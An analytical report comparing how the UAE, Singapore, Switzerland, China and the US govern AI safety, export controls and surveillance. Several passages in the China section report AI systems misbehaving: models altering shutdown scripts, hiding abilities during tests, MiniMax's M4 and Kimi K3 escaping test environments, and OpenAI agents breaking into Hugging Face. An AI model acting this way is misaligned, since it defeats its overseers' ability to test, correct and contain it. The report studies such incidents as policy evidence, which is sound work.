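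The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, moved the UAE into its most favoured group of countries in July 2026. Commentators disagree about how far this loosened the controls. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes almost unrestricted access to AI chips without the earlier security conditions, and warns that Chinese customers may be able to use the chips remotely through Emirati data centres. Lawyers read the rule more narrowly. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that only approved entities get the chips, and National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) says the press exaggerated the change. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that the head of Core42, a G42 subsidiary, also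 called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the rule would strengthen AI security. But Core42 is one of the companies that no longer need licences, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

G42's new status is temporary. Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that it had nine months to become an American company. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) reported that by September it was in early talks to bring in an American majority owner or create a new company in the United States.

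Outsiders can't easily judge how well the UAE met the earlier conditions. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 before July, so there was little time to test its compliance. The American government cited the UAE's commitment to export controls as a reason for the upgrade, but Baker McKenzie lists other reasons unrelated to AI security, including trade and help in the war with Iran. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still operate in the UAE. A source told Reuters that organised smugglers had sent AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

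Private interests may also have influenced the American side. Before the November 2025 licences, Tahnoon paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency company that relatives of Trump and of his envoy Steve Witkoff had started, according to Just Security. The timing doesn't prove a connection. Selectorate theory associates private rewards with autocracies, but here an elected government relaxed its own safeguards while its leader's family had money at stake. Members of Congress raised concerns about the UAE's links with China but did not stop the change.

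### AI safety and the UAE's use of power

On AI safety alone, the UAE resembles many democratic middle powers. It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing in September 2026, and G42 has published a safety framework. These steps required little and are not binding. Removing Chinese equipment probably required more of G42, but it protected American technology and did not make any model safer.

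In November 2026, the UAE and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. They signed alongside the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the UK (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Better security could keep powerful models away from criminals, but it also protects the American lead over China. Democracies and autocracies both had reasons to sign that have little to do with concern for others.

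The UAE has shown much less restraint with other kinds of power. Former American intelligence officers helped it hack the phones and computers of activists, journalists and foreign officials, and in 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges. In 2018, a UAE court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whom the hackers had targeted, to ten years in prison over his online criticism of the government. Tahnoon oversees the country's security services as national security adviser and also chairs G42, its leading AI company.

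Sudan is the most serious case. In January 2024 a panel of UN experts said there were credible reports that the UAE was supplying the Rapid Support Forces through Chad. A year later the American government concluded that the militia had committed genocide. The UAE denies arming it. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention, but the court dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because the UAE had joined the convention with a reservation that kept such disputes out of the court. An AI agreement signed by the UAE would also need to be checked for such reservations.

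These actions are strong evidence that the Emirati government might deliberately misuse AI. A government that hacks its critics, and probably supplies a militia accused of genocide, would be dangerous with AI that made surveillance or warfare cheaper. The actions are much weaker evidence that it would let AI cause accidents or escape human control. The Emirati rulers would lose power in such a disaster, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it.

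Democracies have also fuelled wars in the region. The United States and Britain sold weapons to Saudi Arabia while it was bombing Yemen. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had approved British sales unlawfully, because they had not properly assessed whether earlier attacks broke the laws of war. Congress voted the same year to end American military support for the campaign. Neither decision had much lasting effect, since Trump vetoed the resolution and Britain resumed approvals in 2020. But no Emirati court or parliament has the power to challenge the country's rulers in this way.

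### Singapore's safety work

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959. Opposition parties can win seats, but in 2025 the ruling party took 87 of the 97 elected seats with about 66 per cent of the vote. The World Bank's governance indicators put Singapore at or near the top of the world for government effectiveness, but only around the middle for voice and accountability. If careful AI policy depends mainly on competent and honest officials, Singapore's should be among the best in the world.

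Singapore's practical work on AI is impressive for a country of six million people. In 2022 it introduced AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can run on their own systems. The software measures qualities such as fairness and robustness. Companies also answer questions about how they manage risks, and the software produces a report without a pass or fail grade. In 2024 Singapore released a similar tool, Project Moonshot, for large language models. Anyone can use both for free. In January 2026 it published guidance on AI agents, which advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to require human approval for important actions.

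In 2024, a university research centre that had received S$50 million in government funding became Singapore's AI safety institute. It has led joint tests for the international network of such institutes. One test examined models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Companies have less commercial reason to fix this for speakers of poorer countries' languages, so publishing the results helps people the market may neglect. This is good evidence of prosocial conduct by a government that V-Dem classes as an autocracy.

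Almost all of Singapore's AI guidance is voluntary. The country does have binding rules on some uses of AI, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates. But like Britain and Canada, it has not required developers of powerful models to test them.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, while many AI researchers were in Singapore for a major conference, the government helped bring together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were on the planning committee.

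The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, divides the research into three areas:

- assessing risk, for example by measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon
- developing systems that reliably do what their designers intend
- controlling systems after their release, by monitoring them and stepping in when they misbehave

Each area is meant to catch some of the failures that the others miss. The document also explains why rivals might cooperate on this research. Competing aircraft makers share safety information because crashes hurt the whole industry, and AI developers likewise have little to gain from keeping some safety methods secret.

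The Singapore Consensus shows that American and Chinese researchers can agree on technical priorities even while their governments compete. But it did not commit anyone to spend money, publish results or delay a model. The participants came as experts, so they could not make promises for their governments.

Singapore's neutrality probably mattered more than its form of government. It has close defence ties with the United States and extensive trade with China, and a complete split between the two countries would hurt it badly. It therefore makes itself useful to both partly out of self-interest. Britain, a democracy, had also brought the two countries together at Bletchley, so both kinds of regime can host them.

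Singapore has long supported shared rules because, as a small state, it can't protect itself by force. It founded the UN's Forum of Small States in 1992, and in 2024 it worked with Rwanda to produce an AI handbook for the forum's members. Singapore's example suggests that size may explain some behaviour that people usually credit to democracy. Classic studies of middle powers found that Canada and Norway also supported international institutions partly because they could not impose their will alone.

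### What Singapore's critics can't do

Singapore's government limits the scrutiny that might expose its mistakes. A 2019 law lets ministers order people to correct or remove online statements the ministers consider false, though people can appeal to the courts. Even a lone protester needs a police permit almost everywhere outside one park. The main law on personal data exempts public agencies, which follow separate rules. If a ministry's AI system harmed people, journalists and campaigners would have fewer ways to find out and force a response than in most democracies.

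Singapore's government secretly broke a promise about its pandemic contact-tracing data, then admitted it and partly backed down, even though it had little fear of losing an election. In 2020 ministers said that the government would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 a junior minister, answering a question in parliament, said that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

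Germany had a similar scandal. In late 2021, police in Mainz obtained contact details from an app called Luca while investigating a death. Prosecutors apologised when the case became public. German law already prohibited police from obtaining this data, whereas Singapore's law had allowed it.

Singapore has also responded to criticism of its conduct abroad. In May 2023 Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported that companies in Singapore had supplied Myanmar's army with $254 million of equipment since the 2021 coup. He found no sign that the government had approved the trade. Singapore investigated, and by Andrews's count the trade fell from $110 million to $10 million a year. Singapore's wish to protect its reputation as a financial centre probably helped. The UAE also has a valuable one, but it has responded to criticism over Sudan mainly with denials.

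### Comparison with a rich democracy

Switzerland is a useful comparison for Singapore because both are small, very rich and well administered, and neither hosts a frontier developer. The table compares the two countries with the UAE on the five signs of prosocial conduct.

| Sign | UAE | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on its own developers | None at national level | On some uses of AI, but no testing duty for powerful models | None specific to general-purpose AI |
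| Openness about incidents | Very little public scrutiny | Admitted police access to tracing data when asked in parliament | Parliament investigated a spying scandal after journalists exposed it |
| Restraint in surveillance and weapons | Hacked dissidents and stands accused of arming a militia | Extensive police cameras, but reduced the arms trade with Myanmar | Voters approved wider surveillance powers in 2016 |
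| Support for shared rules | Signed the September 2026 call for testing | Signed the same call and leads joint tests | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2025 |
| Spending on safety research | Mostly spends on building AI | Public institute and free testing tools | University research and an openly documented public model |

Singapore has done more than Switzerland on AI safety, even though Switzerland is one of the world's most democratic countries. This supports governance quality as an explanation, but Switzerland is well governed too, so priorities must also matter. Singapore decided to specialise in testing AI, while Switzerland could rely on its neighbours' laws.

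Switzerland is better at exposing what its government hides, though sometimes very slowly. For decades American intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to other governments. Journalists revealed this in 2020, and a parliamentary committee found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. An Emirati institution would be very unlikely to publish a similar report about the country's security services.

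The UAE's income per head is closer to Canada's. Like the UAE, Canada has no binding law on powerful AI models, but it funds a safety institute. The UAE has spent much more on building AI than on making it safer, which may reflect its ambition to host a frontier developer as much as its form of government.

Comparing the UAE with Singapore also helps separate the effects of administrative skill from those of limits on rulers. Both governments carry out large projects well, but V-Dem scores Singapore 0.77 for courts, laws and other constraints on government, and the UAE only 0.26. Singapore has behaved far better abroad, as we would expect if constraints matter more than competence. But the two differ in other ways. Emirati rulers can pay for foreign interventions with oil money instead of raising money from voters, and the UAE is near several weak states where it can intervene. Singapore's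 leaders must also win millions of real votes, even if the system favours them.

### Does good behaviour under pressure count?

Sceptics have good reason to discount much of the Emirati record. G42 gave up Chinese equipment when it needed American chips, which shows that pressure worked but not that the UAE would be careful without it. The UAE also spends heavily on its image, which gives it a reason to sign safety declarations. Desrosiers and Cheeseman argue that authoritarian middle powers use respectable diplomacy to distract from what they do elsewhere, and the UAE fits that description well.

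The same discount has to apply to democracies. The Netherlands stopped the chip-equipment maker ASML from sending its most advanced machines to China after heavy American lobbying that began under the first Trump administration. This is probably the most consequential limit any middle power has placed on AI development, and the Dutch government might not have imposed it without that pressure. Democratic leaders also enjoy the prestige of hosting summits.

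Nobody forced Britain to create its testing institute or Singapore to give away testing software, so these actions still count as evidence of how each government chooses to act. The UAE and Singapore, unlike Britain, also signed the September call while Washington was rejecting international regulation. Their signatures are some evidence of independence, although Washington had little reason to punish anyone for signing a non-binding text.

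Concern for reputation restrains a government only when others can see what it does. Democracies have a real advantage here because their journalists, courts and legislators can expose hidden conduct. This matters particularly for AI, since a government could train or use a dangerous system inside a guarded data centre. Singapore has some of this scrutiny and the UAE has very little. But Crypto AG went unexposed for decades in a liberal democracy, and AI may do its damage much faster.

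The new American rule reduces supervision of G42, but the company remains under pressure because it needs to find American owners by about April 2027 to keep its access to chips. Its conduct until then is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with less supervision. If it does become an American company, its conduct will be even weaker evidence of what the Emirati government would do by itself.

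## China and the United States: does fear of losing control make a state careful?

People who expect autocracies to handle AI badly usually have China in mind. They worry that the Chinese Communist Party would neglect the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and would use any AI it could control to stay in power forever. Others argue that a government so preoccupied with control has more reason than any other to fear AI it can't control.

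### The case against a Chinese lead

The argument often begins with China's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans and its treatment of dissidents. A more ambitious version is about the long-term future. If superintelligence gave one country lasting dominance, that country's political system would shape the lives of far more people than are alive today, and perhaps of conscious machines too. The most important question would then be whether the system could still discover and correct its moral mistakes.

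On assumptions favorable to the Chinese Communist Party, most people might live comfortably under Chinese dominance. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police what people say, although secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control in the past. Central planning failed in the twentieth century partly because planners couldn't process enough information, and superintelligent AI might solve that problem.

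The greater loss would be moral progress. Over recent centuries, reformers have persuaded societies to take more account of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, often by offending powerful people. Such reform is easier where people can publish unpopular ideas and organise around them. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more pluralist, which suggests that the obstacle is the mainland's government rather than its culture. This argument is weakest in assuming that an American future would be much better. The United States has factory farms on an enormous scale, and a democracy can elect leaders who try to keep power permanently.

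Fewer people work on how to control superintelligence in China than in the United States, so a Chinese lead might mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover. That lead would probably also be narrow, because the United States is ahead now, and both countries would then hurry. A large American lead would give American companies time to slow down at the critical moment, if they chose to. But the Chinese state might merge its companies' projects, which would end the race between them.

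The effect on war is harder to judge. A country far behind might accept that it had lost, or it might attack before its rival's advantage became permanent. Either could happen whichever country led.

Some participants in an online debate, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, give two reasons to worry more about Chinese artificial general intelligence that don't depend on anyone's values. They expect Chinese censorship to hide early accidents and reckless decisions from the rest of the world. They also think American voters, courts and newspapers could obstruct a badly run project, or a person who tried to seize power with AI. One participant replies that the leading laboratories publish little in any country. Another expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally. Others respond that China's president, Xi Jinping, opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American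 policy can change quickly after an election.

### Why a controlling party might be careful

The opposing argument is that fear of losing control would make the Chinese Communist Party careful with AI, even if it had no better motive. The party tolerates no rival organisation, and it would see a data centre full of systems smarter than its officials as a rival. It already supervises Chinese companies closely, so it could step in without waiting for a leak and a public outcry. It has also accepted slower growth in AI for the sake of other goals. Stopping a dangerous AI would protect people everywhere else too, even if the party did it purely to save itself.

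Fear of losing control gives the Chinese Communist Party a reason to be careful only with AI that might escape its control. The party would welcome an obedient AI, which could watch for disloyalty more reliably than human officials do. A ruler who fears losing power may rush to acquire such a system, especially if a foreign rival might get it first. American leaders would also lose everything in an AI takeover, so the argument that China would be more careful holds only if Chinese leaders take the risk more seriously or are better able to act on it.

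Supporters of the argument cite three examples of China putting other goals ahead of AI. In the best-known example, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow their sale to China, although the officials approved some purchases in January 2026. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on what its authors learned around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, found that Chinese companies still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell-class chips, through partners abroad. Discouraging H200 purchases therefore helped Chinese chipmakers without depriving other Chinese companies of the chips they used to train the most powerful models.

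Chinese courts have also ruled in favour of workers replaced by AI. In a case that a Hangzhou court publicised in April 2026, a company offered a quality supervisor a job at 40 per cent less pay after AI took over his work, then dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled that this did not meet the legal conditions for ending his contract. Such rulings make replacing people with AI more expensive, but don't limit how powerful a model anyone may train. They fit a fear of unemployment better than a fear of rogue AI. Graylin lists job creation and social stability among the four measures used to judge regional leaders in China.

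The third example is money. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Even with an estimated $56 billion of Chinese government spending added, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of the American figure. But the private figures leave out what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue, and American restrictions on investing in China may have reduced the Chinese total. The gap may also be closing. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. That is about as much as private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

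The chip policy and the court rulings show that Beijing will put self-sufficiency and jobs ahead of some growth in AI, but they aren't evidence that it fears losing control of the technology. Its statements and rules about loss of control are a better test of whether it does.

### Beijing's warnings

Chinese officials' warnings about losing control of AI have become more specific. In September 2024, a government-backed safety framework said that AI might copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 edition added that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent. In July 2026, Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke that he could have written Xi's remarks on safety himself.

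China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people might be unable to predict or control. The framework describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities during tests and broke into real systems outside a test environment. The committee wants the government to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls innovation the "first priority", although it makes preventing risk the starting point and aim of governance.

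The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second edition of the framework was not a binding regulation, though it might preview future standards. Other evidence suggests that fear of losing control does not dominate policy. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That belief gives them less reason to slow its development.

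### What China's binding rules target

China has no single AI law. Its main rules for chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

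Under technical requirements published in February 2024, a company preparing for that assessment must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. It must also assemble one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every question about China.

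These tests are stricter than anything American companies face before a launch, but they have little to do with whether people could shut a model down. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so a laboratory can build and use a dangerous system internally without the assessment. An AI that escaped human control might well do so before its release.

Chinese regulators still emphasize political content. A July 2026 report by two research groups found that officials had increasingly written political requirements into technical standards for generative AI, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that, in practice, the regulators took "safety" to mean security and control of information, and paid less attention to biological or chemical misuse.

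Some newer rules do protect people from harm. A regulation finalised in April 2026 bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for under-14s who use AI companions, though the government softened several other requirements (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). China's top court has set out when people can claim damages. Someone harmed by AI software must show that the provider was at fault, while a stricter standard applies to robots (Yablonskaya 2026, in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). By contrast, a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

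China's guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, address control more directly. In May 2026 its internet regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to the Straits Times.

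### What American rules target

The American federal government has imposed even fewer limits. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Since then his administration has called for a "light touch" and repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed Standard AI Safety Guardrails With Xi*. It has shown more interest in the political content of models' output. A July 2025 order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, a much narrower form of political control than China's.

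California went further on catastrophic risk. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Binding tests before a public launch | Conditions on federal purchases |
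| Catastrophic risk | A detailed national framework without legal force | Binding duties to publish and follow a safety framework in California |
| Models used only inside a company | Exempt from the Interim Measures | California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Whistleblowers at AI companies | Protection proposed in an expert draft law | California protects employees who report catastrophic risks |

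California's law is the best American evidence that democracies restrain their own AI companies, because many of the world's leading developers are based there. But the companies write their own frameworks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. Like the EU's rules on Mistral, the law also depended on an elected body that the national leader didn't control. California's government was free to defy the president, whereas in China, Xi would soon remove a provincial government that passed a law against his wishes.

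### Safety research and company ratings

Chinese researchers now publish a substantial amount of work on the risks of frontier AI. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month. Its count rose to about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), so output almost quadrupled in about two years. The figures don't measure quality. Most of the research groups are at universities, so companies may be contributing much less.

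China has also built institutions for this work. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025, calls itself the counterpart of the British and American safety institutes, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps its most technically capable member. However, he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve the model, a weakness it shares with Britain's institute.

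In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked four American companies above every Chinese one. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed, ahead of America's xAI and China's DeepSeek, which both failed. Nationality is still a poor guide to an individual company's rank, since American companies came first and seventh out of nine.

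The index supports part of the claim that the Chinese state already makes companies careful. Its reviewers thought the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. They also called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI. A company that does this guards only against the risks its regulator prioritizes, which are mainly political.

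The reviewers found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. None of the nine companies scored above C− for preparing to keep advanced AI under control. Even the companies that ranked higher on the index therefore did poorly, and much of the American advantage comes from publishing more.

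Chinese and American companies differ greatly in how often they publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match safety results to only 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and 9 had results at or before launch, as reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. The count also includes models from as early as 2021, before many developers anywhere published such results, and no American count uses the same method.

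Chinese practice has changed since the index. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that around the start of December DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks. The start-up MiniMax withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public and disclosed that the model had exploited a chain of security flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

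Chinese developers often release their models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, which complicates the comparison. Anyone can download such a model and alter it, including its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American think tank, treats these models as a serious threat to American security. But they also benefit people outside China. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used a Chinese open model to investigate because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

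### Who hears the bad news

A ruler who fears losing control of AI can stop a dangerous system only if someone reports it. In autocracies, the people who know about a problem often have reason to keep quiet. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him. Tens of millions of people died in the famine.

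Modern China is better informed, but officials still hide failures. At the start of the pandemic, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about the virus. After floods in Zhengzhou in 2021, a central government investigation found that local officials had concealed or delayed reporting 139 dead or missing people. Beijing published that finding months after the floods, but a warning about AI that arrives that late may be useless.

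AI testing in China has a less visible version of the problem. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but that the institute anonymized most of the results it published. Companies may be more willing to take part on those terms, and officials may see the names, but users abroad cannot tell which models to avoid.

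American companies hide bad news too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticise Meta for enforcing a similar agreement against a former employee. Even a regulator may learn of an incident only when the company chooses to disclose it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

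The two systems differ more in what happens after someone speaks up. An American employee who goes to the press may lose a job or face a lawsuit, but the press can publish the story and legislators can ask about it. Thorbecke's column mentions reports of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. A Chinese employee would do better to warn the authorities privately. For fear of losing control to make the Chinese state careful, only that private channel has to work, but the Great Leap Forward shows that it can fail when leaders have staked their reputations on a policy. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that scholars have proposed protecting whistleblowers in an expert draft of a Chinese AI law.

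Outside testing is a partial remedy, and China's open models make it easier. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the limits of its test environment. The institute didn't need Beijing's permission to run the test, because anyone could download the model. But it couldn't have used this method to learn about an accident during training or a system that Moonshot had never released.

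### When someone proposed slowing down

In September 2026, several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, which tested how much both governments feared losing control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

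Chinese state media called the proposal for a joint slowdown a "Cold War playbook", which counts against the prediction that fear would make China hold back. But China is behind, and a joint slowdown could preserve the American lead. A government could be very worried about AI and still reject a slowdown for that reason.

Mutual distrust makes a joint slowdown even harder. *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (Axios, 2026) cites an expert who said that Beijing had used earlier safety talks mainly to gather information, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. Graylin's Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, but several supported an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

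### Why two rivals can't isolate regime type

An example shows how a race can hide differences in caution. Suppose each country can either develop AI slowly or rush. The table gives the benefit one country expects from each choice.

| Its own choice | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 6 | 1 |
| Rush | 8 | 3 |

Suppose rushing AI development is worth 8 to a country if its rival is careful and 3 if its rival also rushes, while being careful is worth 6 and 1 in the same cases. Rushing is worth 2 more whatever the rival does, so both countries rush, even though both would be better off if neither did. Now suppose one government fears losing control of AI, and this fear lowers the value it places on rushing by 1.5. Rushing is then worth 6.5 or 1.5 to that government, which is still more than 6 or 1, so it rushes anyway. An observer would see both countries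 behave identically, although one is much more worried. The fear would change that government's behavior only if it lowered the value of rushing by more than 2.

China and the United States also differ in far more than regime type. American companies have more chips and are closer to the frontier. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the Chinese industry and government policy have pushed its developers to compete in other ways. Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. If they are right, China's thin record of testing may be partly due to American export controls rather than entirely to autocracy.

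The countries also react to each other, so they are not independent examples. American politicians cite Chinese competition as a reason to avoid regulation, and Beijing promotes open models partly in response to American restrictions. If one country had a different government, the other's policy would probably be different too. Policy has also changed a lot within the United States, from Biden's testing order to Trump's rejection of constraints. Both men won competitive elections, though American democracy has weakened since 2025 by V-Dem's measure.

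### What carries over to middle powers

The race matters much less to a country that cannot win it. In the example above, a middle power without a frontier developer would gain little from rushing, so a fear worth 1.5 could decide its policy. Differences between democracies and autocracies might therefore be easier to see among middle powers than between China and the United States. Canada and the UAE both signed the September call for mandatory testing, which is some evidence that they share an interest in restraining the two leading countries.

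China's treatment of political content suggests that a strict AI law in another autocracy may exist mainly to protect the rulers. The number of provisions in such a law is therefore a poor measure of whether it makes anyone else safer. Democracies need the same scrutiny when their governments use AI rules to favour their own politics. Secrecy is also a problem in any country where employees and journalists cannot safely report failures.

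Chinese companies' low grades reflect China's regulators, chip shortages and position in the race, so they do not predict how G42 or a Singaporean developer would behave. Similarly, Trump's refusal to slow down does not show what Britain or Japan would do, since neither has a comparable lead to protect. Even if Emirati rulers fear losing control of AI, they could act on that fear only in their own data centres. They could not control a dangerous model built in California or Hangzhou, and neither could Canada.

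## AI surveillance: who builds, sells and uses it

A government can use AI against its own citizens without a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek. Suppliers in dozens of countries sell cameras that recognise faces and software that searches the footage. Middle powers and much poorer states therefore have real choices to make about surveillance, as buyers and often as sellers.

### Which governments have it

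One of the first global counts of AI surveillance came from Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment. For Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and academic articles on 176 countries. They looked for three kinds of system:

- "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, which send data from cameras and sensors across a city to a command centre
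- facial recognition
- smart policing, which uses data to predict crimes or direct officers

Feldstein found at least one form of AI surveillance in 75 countries. It was most common in liberal democracies, where 51 per cent had it, compared with 41 per cent of both electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of adoption. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had AI surveillance. Wealth probably explains part of both patterns. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had the technology.

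By 2022 the number of countries with AI surveillance had risen to 97, including 52 democracies, according to *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022). These figures come from Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which covers 179 countries. V-Dem counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies in 2021, so about 58 per cent of democracies and 50 per cent of autocracies had AI surveillance. Some of the increase since 2019 may come from a broader definition, because the update also includes software that monitors social media.

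The true gap could be smaller or even reversed. Journalists and public contracts reveal much more about police equipment in Germany than in Turkmenistan. In 2019 Feldstein left out several countries where he had only anecdotal evidence, including Turkmenistan, Belarus and Azerbaijan, all autocracies. The index also gives each country only a yes or no, so a country where one city is trying out a camera system counts as much as China, where police in Xinjiang combine facial recognition with monitoring of people's phones and social media.

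### Having the tools and abusing them

Police can use the same facial recognition system to find a missing child or the organiser of a protest. Feldstein's index doesn't distinguish between these uses, partly because governments hide what they do. He takes three tests of legitimate surveillance from international human rights law. Surveillance has to be allowed by a clear and public law, be necessary and proportionate, and serve the public instead of the people in power.

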